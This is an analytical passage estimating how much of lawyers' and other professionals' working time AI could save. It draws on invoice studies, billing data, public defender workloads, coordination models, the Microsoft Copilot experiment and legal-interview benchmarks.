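McKinsey estimated in the same period that lawyers could automate 23% of their time, the figure used in the top row of the Amdahl's law table. The consultant Peter Nussey compared the two estimates in Legal IT Insider. McKinsey started from 12 legal tasks based on O*NET, identified the abilities each task requires, such as retrieving information or sensing emotion, and then asked whether existing technology had those abilities. The estimate for lawyers was part of an analysis of about 800 occupations and 2,000 work activities, described in *A future that works* (Kane, 2017).

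According to an article by Steve Lohr, McKinsey counted a technology as current if it was widely available or at least being tested in a laboratory. Its 23% is therefore the share of time that technology could in principle take over, which is close to *s*. Remus and Levy's 13% is an estimate of the time lawyers would actually save. Their 85% for document review allows for the lawyers who train the software and check its output, so it already subtracts at least some of the checking time *c*. For a lawyer who bills 40 hours a week, 13% is about five hours and 23% is about nine.

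The studies also describe different jobs. McKinsey's list includes arbitrating disputes and drafting legislation, which few law-firm lawyers do, and has no separate entry for negotiation. Nussey noted at the time of his comparison that McKinsey had not published its automation estimates for each task, so readers couldn't trace the 23% to particular activities. McKinsey put paralegals at 69%, three times the figure for lawyers. Firms differ in which tasks they give paralegals, so lawyers at two firms that do the same legal work could have quite different values of *s*.

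### Junior and senior lawyers

Many forecasts assume that AI will affect the most junior lawyers first because their work is the simplest. The invoices include each lawyer's rank, so Remus and Levy could check this for the largest firms. Applying their assumed cuts to each rank gives the bottom row of this table.

| Type of task | Associates, up to 2 years | Associates, over 2 years | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
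| Document review (85% cut) | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Tasks with a 19% cut | 34.9% | 38.5% | 44.7% |
| Tasks with a 5% cut | 56.3% | 56.6% | 54.2% |
| Implied fall in hours | 16.7% | 14.0% | 12.1% |

Beginning lawyers have the largest share of work time that software could replace, but partners' share is less than five percentage points lower. Beginners spend more of their hours on document review, while partners spend more on analysis and strategy (31.1% against 23.5%), which software could partly automate.

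The share of hard-to-automate work barely changes with rank. Junior associates spend 13.9% of their billed time investigating facts, which often means interviewing people, while partners spend 6.7%. Partners spend more time advising clients (14.8%, compared with 8.3% for junior associates). Advising clients takes more experience than interviewing people, but both involve unscripted conversation. Remus and Levy concluded that this is why senior lawyers' work is about as hard to automate as junior lawyers' work.

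The invoices probably understate how routine junior work was. Firms don't bill all the hours their junior associates work, and a 2011 newspaper report found that 20% of corporate legal departments refused to have first- or second-year lawyers on their matters. The hours a client would refuse to pay for are likely the simplest ones.

### What language models have overtaken

Remus and Levy expected their analysis to hold for roughly a decade, and they knew it might underestimate a radical innovation. Their rating of legal writing is the most obviously outdated part.

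They reasoned that a computer can do a task only if someone can model it as a set of instructions. The instructions may be explicit rules or a statistical model fitted to past examples, such as one that predicts a judge's ruling from the features of earlier cases. Either way, the task needs an underlying structure, and a program that learned from examples will struggle with anything very different from them.

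Remus and Levy put legal writing in the group of tasks with a 5% cut in lawyers' time. They disagreed with commentators who thought software would soon write legal briefs. By 2017 it was already writing short news reports on baseball games, but a game has a fixed structure and a final score, so software can rebuild it from a pitch-by-pitch feed and insert names into prewritten phrases. In a brief, a lawyer has to work out the relevant facts and the applicable law together, because each depends on the other. The same precedent can also support either side, depending on how a lawyer fits it into a line of cases. Remus and Levy described the use of precedent as impossible for a computer to model at the time.

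This was a reasonable reading of the software they examined, but language models don't need anyone to write out the structure of a brief. In January 2026, Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* described AI that drafts briefs, analyses contracts and synthesises case law, and said a brief that once took ten hours might now take five or less. That example is an illustration, not a measurement, but halving the time for legal writing, with every other assumption unchanged, would raise the 13.8% to about 19%.

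Other ratings are also out of date. In due diligence, 2017 software could find a clause only if it had been trained on something similar, so a lawyer had to look for unexpected clauses. In legal research, experts had to break documents into passages and attach practice questions to each one before a system could answer anything. Language models have removed the need for much of that preparation.

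The finding about rank may be more reliable. Legal writing takes up 10.1% of junior associates' billed time, 12.5% of senior associates' and 9.5% of partners', so automating it would not mainly affect junior associates.

### Counting "draft" and "review"

Later billing data also indicate how much legal work consists of reading and writing. After widespread reports of a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, McClead, Lambert and Brown found that the number rested on survey questions about vague activities such as "getting information". They asked CounselLink, LexisNexis's electronic billing service, for data closer to actual work. CounselLink searched the time entries that law firms had submitted to ten companies and counted the descriptions containing "draft" or "review".

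On average, 13% of entries contained "draft" and another 26% contained "review" but not "draft". Together they made up 39% of entries and 47% of fees. Their share of fees ranged from 38% at one company to 61% at another. Entries containing "draft" were worth about one and a half times as much as the average entry, which suggests that drafting comes in longer blocks or that more expensive lawyers do it.

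That is much more than the 22.5% of hours billed to document review, due diligence, document drafting and legal writing at the largest firms in the Sky Analytics data. Part of the difference is probably document work billed as legal analysis and strategy. A lawyer who spends an afternoon reading a contract and deciding what to do about it could easily choose that code and then write "review" in the description. If this is common, much of legal analysis and strategy, the largest category on the invoices, is work with documents, and the 19% cut may be too low for it.

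The search for "review" also picks up entries where a lawyer reviews a client's email or reviews the options with a colleague on the phone. An entry that describes several tasks counts in full if one of them is drafting. But the search misses entries that say "prepare memo" or "research case law", so 47% isn't a strict upper limit. It is also a share of fees, which gives more weight to expensive lawyers than a share of hours would.

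McClead and colleagues guessed that AI could take over half of this work, or about 20% of entries and 23.5% of fees. They acknowledge that the half was a rough assumption. The keyword counts are more useful evidence about *s*. For lawyers who serve large companies, *s* could plausibly reach 0.4 or more of billed time if AI can do most of the drafting and reviewing to an acceptable standard.

### The hours that never reach an invoice

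Billable work is only part of a lawyer's week, and estimates of its share differ. *Lawyers Are Working More, Billing Less* summarises a Bloomberg Law survey of 1,054 legal professionals, in which lawyers reported working an average of 48 hours a week in 2024, 36 of them (75%) billable. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) gives a far lower figure, based on the records of law firms that use Clio's practice-management software. The average lawyer recorded 39% of an eight-hour day as billable in 2025, and Clio projects 42% for 2026, which is about 3.4 hours a day or 17 a week.

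The same gap appeared a decade earlier. Clio's *Legal Trends Report 2016* (2016) compared its users' logs, which showed 2.2 billable hours a day, with a LexisNexis survey in which lawyers said they billed 6.9 hours out of 8.9. Clio took this as a sign that lawyers are less productive than they report.

Exaggeration may be part of it, but there are other explanations. Clio always divides by eight hours, whether the lawyer worked four that day or twelve. Its reports cover many solo practices and small firms, where lawyers run the business as well as practising law. Small firms also have less reason to log every hour. A lawyer who charges a flat fee for a will may never record how long it took. According to Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*, 50% of solo practitioners and 43% of small firms bill exclusively by the hour, whereas Thomson Reuters found that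 90% of corporate legal spending still goes through hourly billing.

State averages in Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* range from 29% of the day in Arkansas to 46% in Nebraska. In Britain, legal professionals surveyed by the software company LEAP estimated that they spend nearly three hours a day on non-billable tasks, according to Legal Support Network's *Legal professionals lose nearly 18 weeks a year to non-billable work*. That would leave about five billable hours in an eight-hour day.

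The size of the unbilled share matters for a forecast because the 13% applies only to billed hours. A lawyer who bills 36 hours out of 48 would save 4.7 hours, or just under 10% of the week. One who bills 17 hours out of 40 would save 2.2 hours, or about 5.5%. AI may save unbilled time too. Over half of the respondents to Bloomberg Law's (2025) survey thought tracking their tasks and hours was inefficient, and software could presumably do much of it. Finding new clients is also unbilled, but much of it is relational work. Without a breakdown of unbilled hours by task, it isn't clear whether *s* is higher or lower for them than for billed hours.

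Law firms don't bill for all the time their lawyers record. Clio calculates that a lawyer records about three billable hours a day (38% of the day), invoices 2.6 of them and is paid for 2.4. Thomson Reuters finds that larger firms recover 85.6% of the value of associates' work, the lowest realization rate of any group. The company suggests that AI can take over the inefficient part of that work without reducing what firms collect. If so, some of the first hours AI saves would be hours that don't appear in invoice data.

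Other hours are billed as the wrong task. Legal research takes up an implausibly low 0.5% of billed time at the largest firms, or 12 minutes in a 40-hour week. Jean O'Grady, a research director at a large law firm, told Remus and Levy that clients dislike paying for a lot of research. The lawyers who prepare the bills may therefore bill research time as legal analysis and strategy or as the task the research was for, or leave it off the bill. Billing it as legal analysis doesn't change the 13% estimate, because the assumed cut is 19% for both tasks. If the time is billed as legal writing, the assumed cut falls to 5%.

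The invoices also leave out lawyers who don't bill large companies. Solo practitioners are about 40% of practising lawyers in the United States, and Remus and Levy acknowledge that their estimate will be too low if solos spend much of their time on matters that a template could handle. Contract lawyers, who had taken over a good deal of the document review, are missing too.

### Public defenders

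Public defenders, the lawyers whom American states and counties provide for people who can't afford one, are a useful comparison because they have no corporate clients and don't send bills. Without bills to prepare, many of them have had no reason to record their time. Boise State University's *2018 Public Defense Workload Study* found that most Idaho counties knew how many cases each defender had but not how long the defender spent on them.

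Missouri has better data, thanks to RubinBrown's *The Missouri Project* (2014), a study for the American Bar Association. Defenders logged their hours by type of case and by task. Training slides published by NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, list 14 tasks in three groups, which with eight types of case makes 112 combinations. FindLaw gives the average hours per case, including these:

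| Type of case | Client communication | Discovery and investigation | Case preparation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder or homicide | 14.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 | 84.5 |
| Sex felony | 6.0 | 7.3 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| Misdemeanour | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Probation violation | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Appeal or post-conviction | 3.1 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 30.3 |

Talking and writing to clients takes 10% of a defender's time on an appeal but half on a probation violation. Case preparation, which includes legal research and drafting, takes 65% of the time on an appeal and a little over a third on a probation violation. Two defenders in the same office could therefore have very different values of *s*, depending on their cases, and an average across the profession would not show this difference.

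The numbers still don't separate out the work that AI could do. "Case preparation" also includes plea negotiations, and "discovery and investigation" includes both reading records and interviewing witnesses. The 14 tasks include preparing for court but not time spent in court, so documents must take up a smaller share of a defender's whole week than the table suggests. Corporate invoices, by contrast, combine court appearances and preparation in a single figure of 13.9%.

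The Missouri study also set standards for how much time defenders should have. FindLaw observed that in murder cases, almost all of the shortfall was in communication with clients, so defenders were doing nearly as much investigation and preparation as the standards called for. If AI shortened the preparation, many of them could spend the saved hours talking to clients.

A newer study covers the whole country but estimates the time that cases need rather than the time lawyers spend on them. According to SMU's *Using the National Public Defense Workload Study*, a panel of 33 defence lawyers estimated the hours that adequate representation requires for each of eight kinds of task in 11 types of case. The categories separate court time from court preparation and put research, motions and other writing in their own group, which is closer to what an estimate of *s* requires. But applying AI's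 savings to the panel's hours would give the reduction in an ideal workload, and an overloaded defender might still work as many hours as before.

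## Meetings, messages and handovers

Professionals spend a large part of the week coordinating through meetings, messages, handovers, scheduling and supervision. The emergency physicians observed in 2019 spent about a quarter of their shift talking with staff and on the phone. AI can summarise a meeting, but the people in it still have to reach agreement. However, a firm that needs fewer people also needs fewer meetings. Coordination could therefore limit how much time AI saves, or it could shrink along with the workforce, depending on why people are coordinating.

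### Why divided work needs coordination

Firms divide work among specialists because people get better with practice and nobody can learn everything. Every division creates a handover, where work passes from one person to the next. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), the person receiving the work has to learn what the last person did, why, and what state the work is in, and the last person has to put it in a form that someone else can pick up. A signed-off specification is easier to hand over than a half-finished argument. Some work isn't worth handing over. A cleaner would wipe the board during a lecture for less money than a professor, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found one and explained what to wipe.

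Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave a simple count of how coordination grows in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). If everyone in a team of *n* people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of communication paths is:

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 communication paths, because each person has *n* − 1 colleagues and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. A team of 5 has 10 paths and a team of 10 has 45, so doubling the team more than quadruples the paths. Brooks used this to explain why adding people to a late software project can make it later. For most workplaces the count is an upper limit, since managers and departments exist partly so that not everyone has to talk to everyone else.

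Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992) asked how far firms should divide work, given these costs. Output per person rises with the number of specialists, because each can learn a narrower field in more depth, but the cost of coordinating them rises too. If *B*(*n*) is the benefit of having *n* specialists and *C*(*n*) is the cost of coordinating them, the best *n* maximises *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*). A firm should stop dividing the work when one more specialist would add more to *C* than to *B*.

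An earlier version of the paper by Demirer and colleagues includes a worked example of this trade-off. Making a product takes three tasks, which last one, two and two hours. The skills they require cost 3, 1 and 2 an hour. The firm pays each worker for all the skills the job requires, whichever task the worker is doing. Handing over the work takes three hours after task 1 and half an hour after task 2.

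| Who does what | Hours on tasks | Hours on handovers | Wage cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 5 | 3.5 | 18.5 |
| One person does tasks 1 and 2, another does task 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 18 |
| One person does task 1, another does tasks 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 | 24 |
| One generalist | 5 | 0 | 30 |

If handovers took no time, three specialists would be cheapest, at 9. When handover time is included, giving the first two tasks to one person is slightly cheaper than using three specialists. The generalist needs the fewest hours but costs the most, because the firm pays for all three skills the whole time.

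AI could make handovers easier, for instance by briefing the next person. Demirer and colleagues expect easier handovers to lead to more specialisation, in which case the firm might not save any time. If both handovers in the example took half as long, three specialists would become the cheapest arrangement, at 13.75 compared with 17 for the previous best. Total handover time would then rise from half an hour to an hour and three-quarters, because the firm would hand work over more often.

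### The Microsoft Copilot experiment

The best evidence on how AI affects coordination is a field experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft. Each firm could buy at most 300 licences at the time, and allocated some at random among workers whose jobs involved a lot of email, meetings and documents. Half the workers in the study got access, and the firms agreed to keep the groups separate for six months. The researchers compared the two groups' software logs, including several months from before the experiment, without seeing the content of anyone's work.

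The researchers report the average effect for everyone with access, including the roughly one in ten who never used Copilot, and the effect for regular users, who used it in at least half of the weeks. Regular users may differ from their colleagues in other ways, which could distort a direct comparison. The researchers instead used the random allocation of licences to estimate the effect on people who became regular users because they had received one.

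| Hours a week | Before | Effect of access | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Working in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

Regular users spent 31% less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly. Their time in meetings didn't fall, even though workers used Copilot more in Teams, the meeting software, than in any other program. The standard errors imply a 95% interval for regular users of about two minutes less in meetings each week to 24 minutes more, so a substantial reduction is very unlikely.

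Dillon and colleagues think that people changed the parts of their work that they could change alone. Anyone can get through their own email faster, but shortening a meeting requires the others to agree. Workers with access did join meetings late or leave early slightly more often, which they could do without anyone's agreement.

Another possibility is that Copilot made meetings more useful, so teams moved more work into them and used up the time they saved. Microsoft found that 16% of early Copilot users who reported saving over half an hour a day spent that time on additional meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment covering 56 of the firms, gave this explanation more weight. It found that meeting time fell significantly in as many firms as it rose. In the later paper, the researchers preferred the coordination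 explanation, partly because time in recurring meetings hadn't changed either.

If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should have more effect on meetings when more of a worker's colleagues have it. The researchers found no significant difference between workers with many such colleagues and workers with few, but this was a weak test. The median worker had only one close colleague with a licence, and even in the half of the sample with more, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had one. An experiment that gave Copilot to whole teams would be much more informative.

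AI may have changed some collaborative work as well as solitary work. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about three days sooner, a 25% reduction, but finished documents they wrote alone no faster. The researchers suggest that people may have been more comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft text. The three days are elapsed time, though, and total time in Word didn't fall, so AI may have shortened the wait between one person's edits and the next without reducing anyone's hours.

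The email saving is probably smaller than it looks, too. The logs count gaps of up to 15 minutes between emails as email time, so a lawyer who drafts a contract all morning and checks the inbox every ten minutes could appear to have spent the whole morning on email. If the lawyer starts answering email in two batches a day, the recorded time falls by hours, even if reading and replying take as long as before. Copilot users also grouped their email into fewer sessions. The earlier report measured only the time spent reading messages, which was 2.8 hours a week, and found that access to Copilot cut it by 12 minutes. That measure leaves out writing, so the true saving is likely to be between 12 minutes and 1.3 hours.

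The Copilot of 2023 and 2024 was also much weaker than the AI of late 2026, so newer tools may save more time on email. But better software doesn't reduce the number of people who have to agree. Even if AI instantly did everything in a 40-hour week except the 5.2 hours of meetings, Amdahl's law would limit the worker's speed-up to 7.7 times.

### What developers report

Software developers have adopted AI faster than most professionals, but their meetings haven't changed much. For *The Fast and Spurious* (2026), Afroz, Feng and colleagues surveyed 415 developers from open-source communities and compared those who often or always use AI with the rest. About nine in ten in each group reported no change in the number of meetings they attend or the time they spend in them. Between 76% and 82% reported no change in the time they spend answering email.

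Of the developers who used AI frequently, 55.9% said they close more work items, compared with 9.1% of the other developers. Afroz and colleagues suggest that current tools mostly support individual tasks, while collaboration depends on shared understanding and negotiation, which are harder to automate.

These are developers' own impressions, and people who get little email have little time to save on it. Still, the answers about meetings match Microsoft's logs. Coordination might increase because when one person's output rises, someone else often has more to read. In the survey, a quarter of frequent users said they take part in more code reviews, compared with a tenth of the others, and some respondents complained that they spend longer reviewing colleagues' AI-generated work than the colleagues spent producing it.

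### Smaller teams

A defender of large job-loss forecasts can object that both studies looked at people in their existing teams. If AI lets one person do the work of two, the firm can have a smaller team with far fewer communication paths. By Brooks's count, halving a team from ten people to five removes 35 of the 45 paths.

Suppose ten people each work 40 hours a week and every pair has to spend an hour a week coordinating. Each person spends nine hours coordinating and 31 on other work, so the team does 310 hours of other work in total. AI then does half of this work, leaving 155 hours for people. If the team still spent 90 hours on coordination, the firm would need 245 hours of labour, or just over six people. But in a team of five, each person spends only four hours coordinating, so the team has 180 hours for other work and five people are enough. Amdahl's law would overestimate the number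 of people needed here, because under that law the time that AI doesn't speed up is fixed.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes people less dependent on their colleagues. MIT Sloan describes a study of developers who began using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Nagle, one of the researchers, observed a "retreat away from teamwork", with developers spending less time conferring with their peers. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, AI saves less experienced developers time they would otherwise spend asking senior colleagues for help. That presumably saves the senior colleagues time as well. In Becker and Murphy's terms, employing another specialist brings less benefit when a generalist can get specialist knowledge from AI, so the best number of specialists falls.

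AI agents may also be easier to coordinate than people. A firm can give every copy of an agent the same files and instructions, and each copy can read a full record of what the others did. A thousand agents can form 499,500 pairs that might need to communicate, but the firm pays no salaries for the time they spend doing it.

The person supervising the agents still has limited time. At Masayoshi Son's estimate of 1,000 agents per employee, spending one minute a day on each agent would take nearly 17 hours. For one person to manage that many, agents would have to pass most of their output to other agents, and the person would have to look only at the end result.

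### When AI does several steps in a row

Demirer and colleagues have a model of this arrangement. They treat production as a sequence of steps, all of which someone or something has to complete. A person can do a step by hand or give it to AI and check the result. If AI succeeds with probability *q* and the person keeps trying until it does, then:

expected time for one step = time to instruct and check one attempt / *q*

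The failure rate *e* is 1 − *q*, and *c* is the time for one attempt divided by the time the step takes by hand. The firm can also let AI do several adjacent steps in a chain, with a person checking only the last one. An attempt at the chain succeeds only if AI gets every step right, so:

expected time for a chain = time to instruct and check the last step / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ)

A longer chain of automated steps fails more often, but it needs only one check per attempt. It can therefore be worth automating a step even when a person would do it faster.

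Suppose a lawyer has to extract the relevant clauses from a contract, summarise them, judge which ones matter to the client, and decide what to advise. The legal steps are invented, but the numbers come from an example by Demirer and colleagues and are treated here as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract clauses | 8 | 6 | 70% | 8.6 |
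| Summarise clauses | 8 | 6 | 70% | 8.6 |
| Judge which matter | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Settle the advice | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |

The lawyer is faster than AI at every step, so choosing the faster option for each step separately would mean using no AI and taking 28 minutes. But if AI extracts and summarises the clauses in one go, the lawyer checks only the summary. AI gets both steps right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so the expected time is 6/0.49 = 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. Handing over both steps therefore cuts the whole job from 28 minutes to 24.2.

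The order of the steps matters as much as AI's ability to do them. If the lawyer had to judge which clauses matter before summarising them, the two steps that suit AI would no longer be adjacent. Any chain would then include a step at which AI usually fails, and doing the work by hand in 28 minutes would again be fastest. Similarly, if the client has to approve the list of clauses in a meeting before the lawyer summarises them, the meeting takes up time and also prevents AI from doing the two steps together. So two jobs with the same substitutable share *s* can get quite different savings from AI.

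Small improvements in AI can also have sudden effects. With these times, giving AI one of the document steps alone is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, but giving it both in a chain is worthwhile above about 61%. If AI's success rate rose from 60% to 62%, the lawyer would go from using no AI to automating both steps.

Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example with three steps. AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time, compared with 95% and 90% for the other two. Assigning each step to AI or a person, whichever is faster, takes 35.4 units of time. Automating all three takes 15.6 units, even with repeated failures at the middle step, while doing the first step by hand takes 25 units on its own.

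That result depends on generous assumptions. The final check has to catch every earlier mistake without taking longer than a check of the last step alone. In the contract example, a summary can be clear and well written even if AI missed a clause during extraction. If the lawyer went back to the contract to look for missing clauses and the check took eight minutes instead of six, the chain would take 16.3 minutes and lose its advantage. In the model, every new attempt also has the same chance of success, whereas AI that misunderstands an unusual clause once may keep misunderstanding it.

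Even so, people do seem to use AI in roughly this way. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of AI exposure, data on what people use Claude for, and the order of steps in documented business processes. AI tends to do consecutive steps, and it is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. AI does less of the work in workflows where the exposed steps are scattered than in others with the same share of exposed steps. A language model generated the order of tasks in O*NET occupations, but practitioners had recorded the order in the business processes, and AI's work was clustered there too. These are correlations, and neighbouring steps may simply resemble each other in ways the data don't capture.

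Chains can also remove handovers. If a paralegal extracted the clauses and spent three minutes passing them on to the lawyer, the two steps would take 19 minutes by hand, and the chain would save almost seven minutes instead of four. Demirer and colleagues expect firms to redraw the boundaries between jobs in the long run to capture these savings. They don't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower. AI reduces the skills that a broad job requires, which favours generalists, but easier handovers favour specialists.

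### What one person with many agents would still have to coordinate

One way to sort coordination time is to ask whether a conversation would still be necessary if one person did all the work on their side. Much of the communication inside a firm would be unnecessary. A partner wouldn't have to explain a case to three associates, and the associates wouldn't have to read the same file, merge their edits or meet to report progress. This time is spent because the work is split among many people, so a forecast shouldn't assume that AI can never replace it.

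Most coordination with outsiders would remain, because the other side in a negotiation has its own interests, a court sets its own dates, and a client's finance department sends documents on its own schedule. Agents could exchange offers on behalf of both sides of a deal, but each side would still have to decide what to accept. Conversations with clients would also remain, for reasons beyond coordination.

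Some firms also deliberately involve a second person. A lawyer may ask a colleague to review an opinion because people are bad at spotting their own mistakes, and a firm needs someone who can take over when a colleague falls ill. Agents could easily cover for an absent colleague, but it is less clear that they could replace an independent reviewer, because copies of the same model may make the same mistakes.

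The partner would instruct and check agents instead of associates, and that time belongs in *c*. It could be less than the time spent supervising associates, but counting supervision as a saving in coordination and leaving it out of *c* would overstate the time AI saves.

Remus and Levy's invoices give a rough idea of how much time goes to coordination. Communications other than advising clients took up 8.8% of billed hours at the largest firms and 5.0% at smaller ones. If size were the only difference, having more people would account for at least 3.8 percentage points, or a little over two-fifths of the largest firms' figure. That would be too high because large firms also handle disputes with more parties, but too low because smaller firms have internal coordination of their own.

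Firms can't save this time until they reorganise. In the ten-person team, AI frees 155 hours a week as soon as it does half of the other work. The remaining 70 hours come from having fewer colleagues to talk to, so they are saved only once five people have left.

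## Tacit knowledge, trust and responsibility

A lawyer who worked alone with a team of AI agents would have no colleagues to meet, but would still negotiate with the other side, question witnesses, advise clients and sign court filings. An hour of work can need a person for at least four reasons, and better AI affects each differently. Forecasters sometimes group all of this work together as the human part of the job that AI can't do.

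| Why the hour needs a person | A lawyer's example | What would free the hour |
|---|---|---|
| The know-how is unwritten | Negotiation | A model that learns it from examples |
| The facts are in people's heads | Fact investigation | A system that asks the right questions and gets honest answers |
| The client values a person | Advising | A change in what clients want |
| A court requires someone responsible | Signing a filing | A change in the rules |

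Most real tasks mix these reasons. A negotiator, for instance, also has to find out what the other side wants.

### Unwritten know-how

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know "more than we can tell". People can recognise a face in a crowd without being able to explain how. An experienced negotiator may sense that an offer presented as final is still negotiable, but struggle to write instructions that would let a beginner do the same.

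David Autor applied this idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Conventional software follows rules a programmer has written, so it can't do a task that nobody can describe. This helps explain why computers took over bookkeeping decades before they could write a tactful email.

How much tacit knowledge limits AI depends on why the knowledge is unwritten. *tacit knowledge and future work debate*, a response to Autor, takes his argument to be that only humans can generate and maintain tacit knowledge, and asks whether someone could codify it after all. Autor's paper was less absolute, because it also described machines that learn from human examples as a possible way around the problem. His 2026 lecture slides present a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which AI has overcome the problem by learning patterns that nobody can reduce to rules,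 so it can draft contracts or advise on strategy.

Customer support is the best test of whether this works in practice. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large software company. A typical chat took 40 minutes, and much of the skill was tacit, such as knowing when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer.

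An AI firm used GPT-3, an early language model, to build a tool that suggested chat replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. It trained the tool on past chats, along with data on whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took. The firm gave extra weight to chats by the best agents, but nobody had to write down what those agents did differently.

Agents got the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The tool increased the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. The 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, based on 5,179 agents, reported increases of 14% overall and 34% for novices.

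Other results suggest that know-how spread. Agents with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as agents with over six months' experience and no tool. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. When the tool broke down, agents who had used it for a few months still worked faster than before they got it, though breakdowns were rare and the estimates are imprecise. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

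This is strong evidence that tacit knowledge isn't a permanent barrier, but it doesn't show that AI could do the agents' job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents followed only 38% of the tool's suggestions on average, and that the tool usually made none in 30% to 40% of chats.

The 15% gain would also be hard to reproduce in a lawyer's meeting. The average chat got only 8.5% shorter, from 43 minutes to just over 39. Much of the remaining gain came from agents handling more chats at once, which a lawyer questioning a witness can't do.

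The tool also depended on records that few lawyers have. The company had full transcripts of three million chats, each with a result that was known soon afterwards. Lawyers often negotiate by phone and in confidence, and after a settlement neither side learns how much further the other would have gone. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about negotiation, but on far fewer complete negotiations with a reliable score. So tacit knowledge may protect negotiators for longer than it protects support agents, mainly because AI has less data to learn from.

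### Facts that people hold

A model that writes as well as a lawyer still needs the facts of the case. Autor's slides include a survey of professionals two weeks after they tried ChatGPT on writing tasks in an experiment. About a third of those who weren't using it at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. An employer can solve part of this problem by giving a model access to the company's files. But if a conversation was never recorded, a person or an AI system has to ask a witness what was said.

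Remus and Levy expected people to keep doing fact investigation because interviewers read facial expressions and change their questions as they learn more. A lawyer may also need to spend hours with a criminal defendant before the defendant trusts them enough to tell the whole story.

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can conduct this kind of interview. It turns 461 Chinese and American court cases into scripts for simulated clients, who describe their side in everyday language and often misunderstand the law. The model playing the lawyer has up to ten exchanges with the client and then writes a legal memo. A panel of AI judges compares the interview and the memo with what the court found.

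The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the facts but only 58% of the follow-up and verification questions that legal experts had listed. Its legal reasoning scored 0.562 out of 1. Models did noticeably worse with clients who were reluctant to talk, or who deferred to the lawyer and didn't know what mattered, but argumentative clients caused much less trouble.

Some models also accepted the client's account too readily. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 95% of the facts and fabricated nothing. But it adopted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether the client had a contractual right to the bonus. Its memo resolved none of the legal issues on the experts' list.

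Zhang and colleagues ranked only models, so the scores don't show how far the models are behind human lawyers, and newer models have come out since. The scores of the OpenAI models in the ranking suggest that models are improving faster at resolving legal issues than at asking the right questions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the score for resolving issues rose from 0.467 to 0.541, while the score for asking the right questions rose only from 0.563 to 0.576.

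AI has done better with real people in job interviews, where the questions are more predictable. In *Voice AI in Firms*, a field experiment with 70,000 applicants, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned some to a human recruiter and others to an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to Chicago Booth, they were also 18% more likely to start the job, and those who started were 6% more likely to stay for at least 30 days. The extra offers therefore probably didn't go mostly to unsuitable people.

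The recruiters still had work to do afterwards. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported that they took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those by humans. Suppose a recruiter normally spends 20 minutes on an interview and 5 on reviewing it. With AI, the recruiter spends 10 minutes reviewing and none interviewing, which saves 60% of the time. If reviewing normally took 20 minutes as well, the recruiter would save nothing. (Both sets of minutes are invented.)

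Legal aid could use the same division of labour. *In With the Old* (2026) describes an online questionnaire that prepares court papers for people in Washington State seeking protection from domestic violence. As a thought experiment, the paper adds an AI chat that would ask what happened, adapt to the person's language and experience of the courts, and draft the statement for the person to correct. A legal aid lawyer could then review it. However, some applicants may be too frightened or ashamed to say much, and the models in *DLawBench* interviewed withdrawn clients badly.

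### Clients who want a person

Part of advising a client is writing the advice, and AI can do that part well. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), several AI models and a human expert advised a client with a consumer complaint, and the human got the lowest score. The paper suggests that the scoring rewarded detail over empathy and practical relevance. One expert and one scenario show little about lawyers in general, but the result makes it hard to argue that clients need a person because AI can't write sensible advice.

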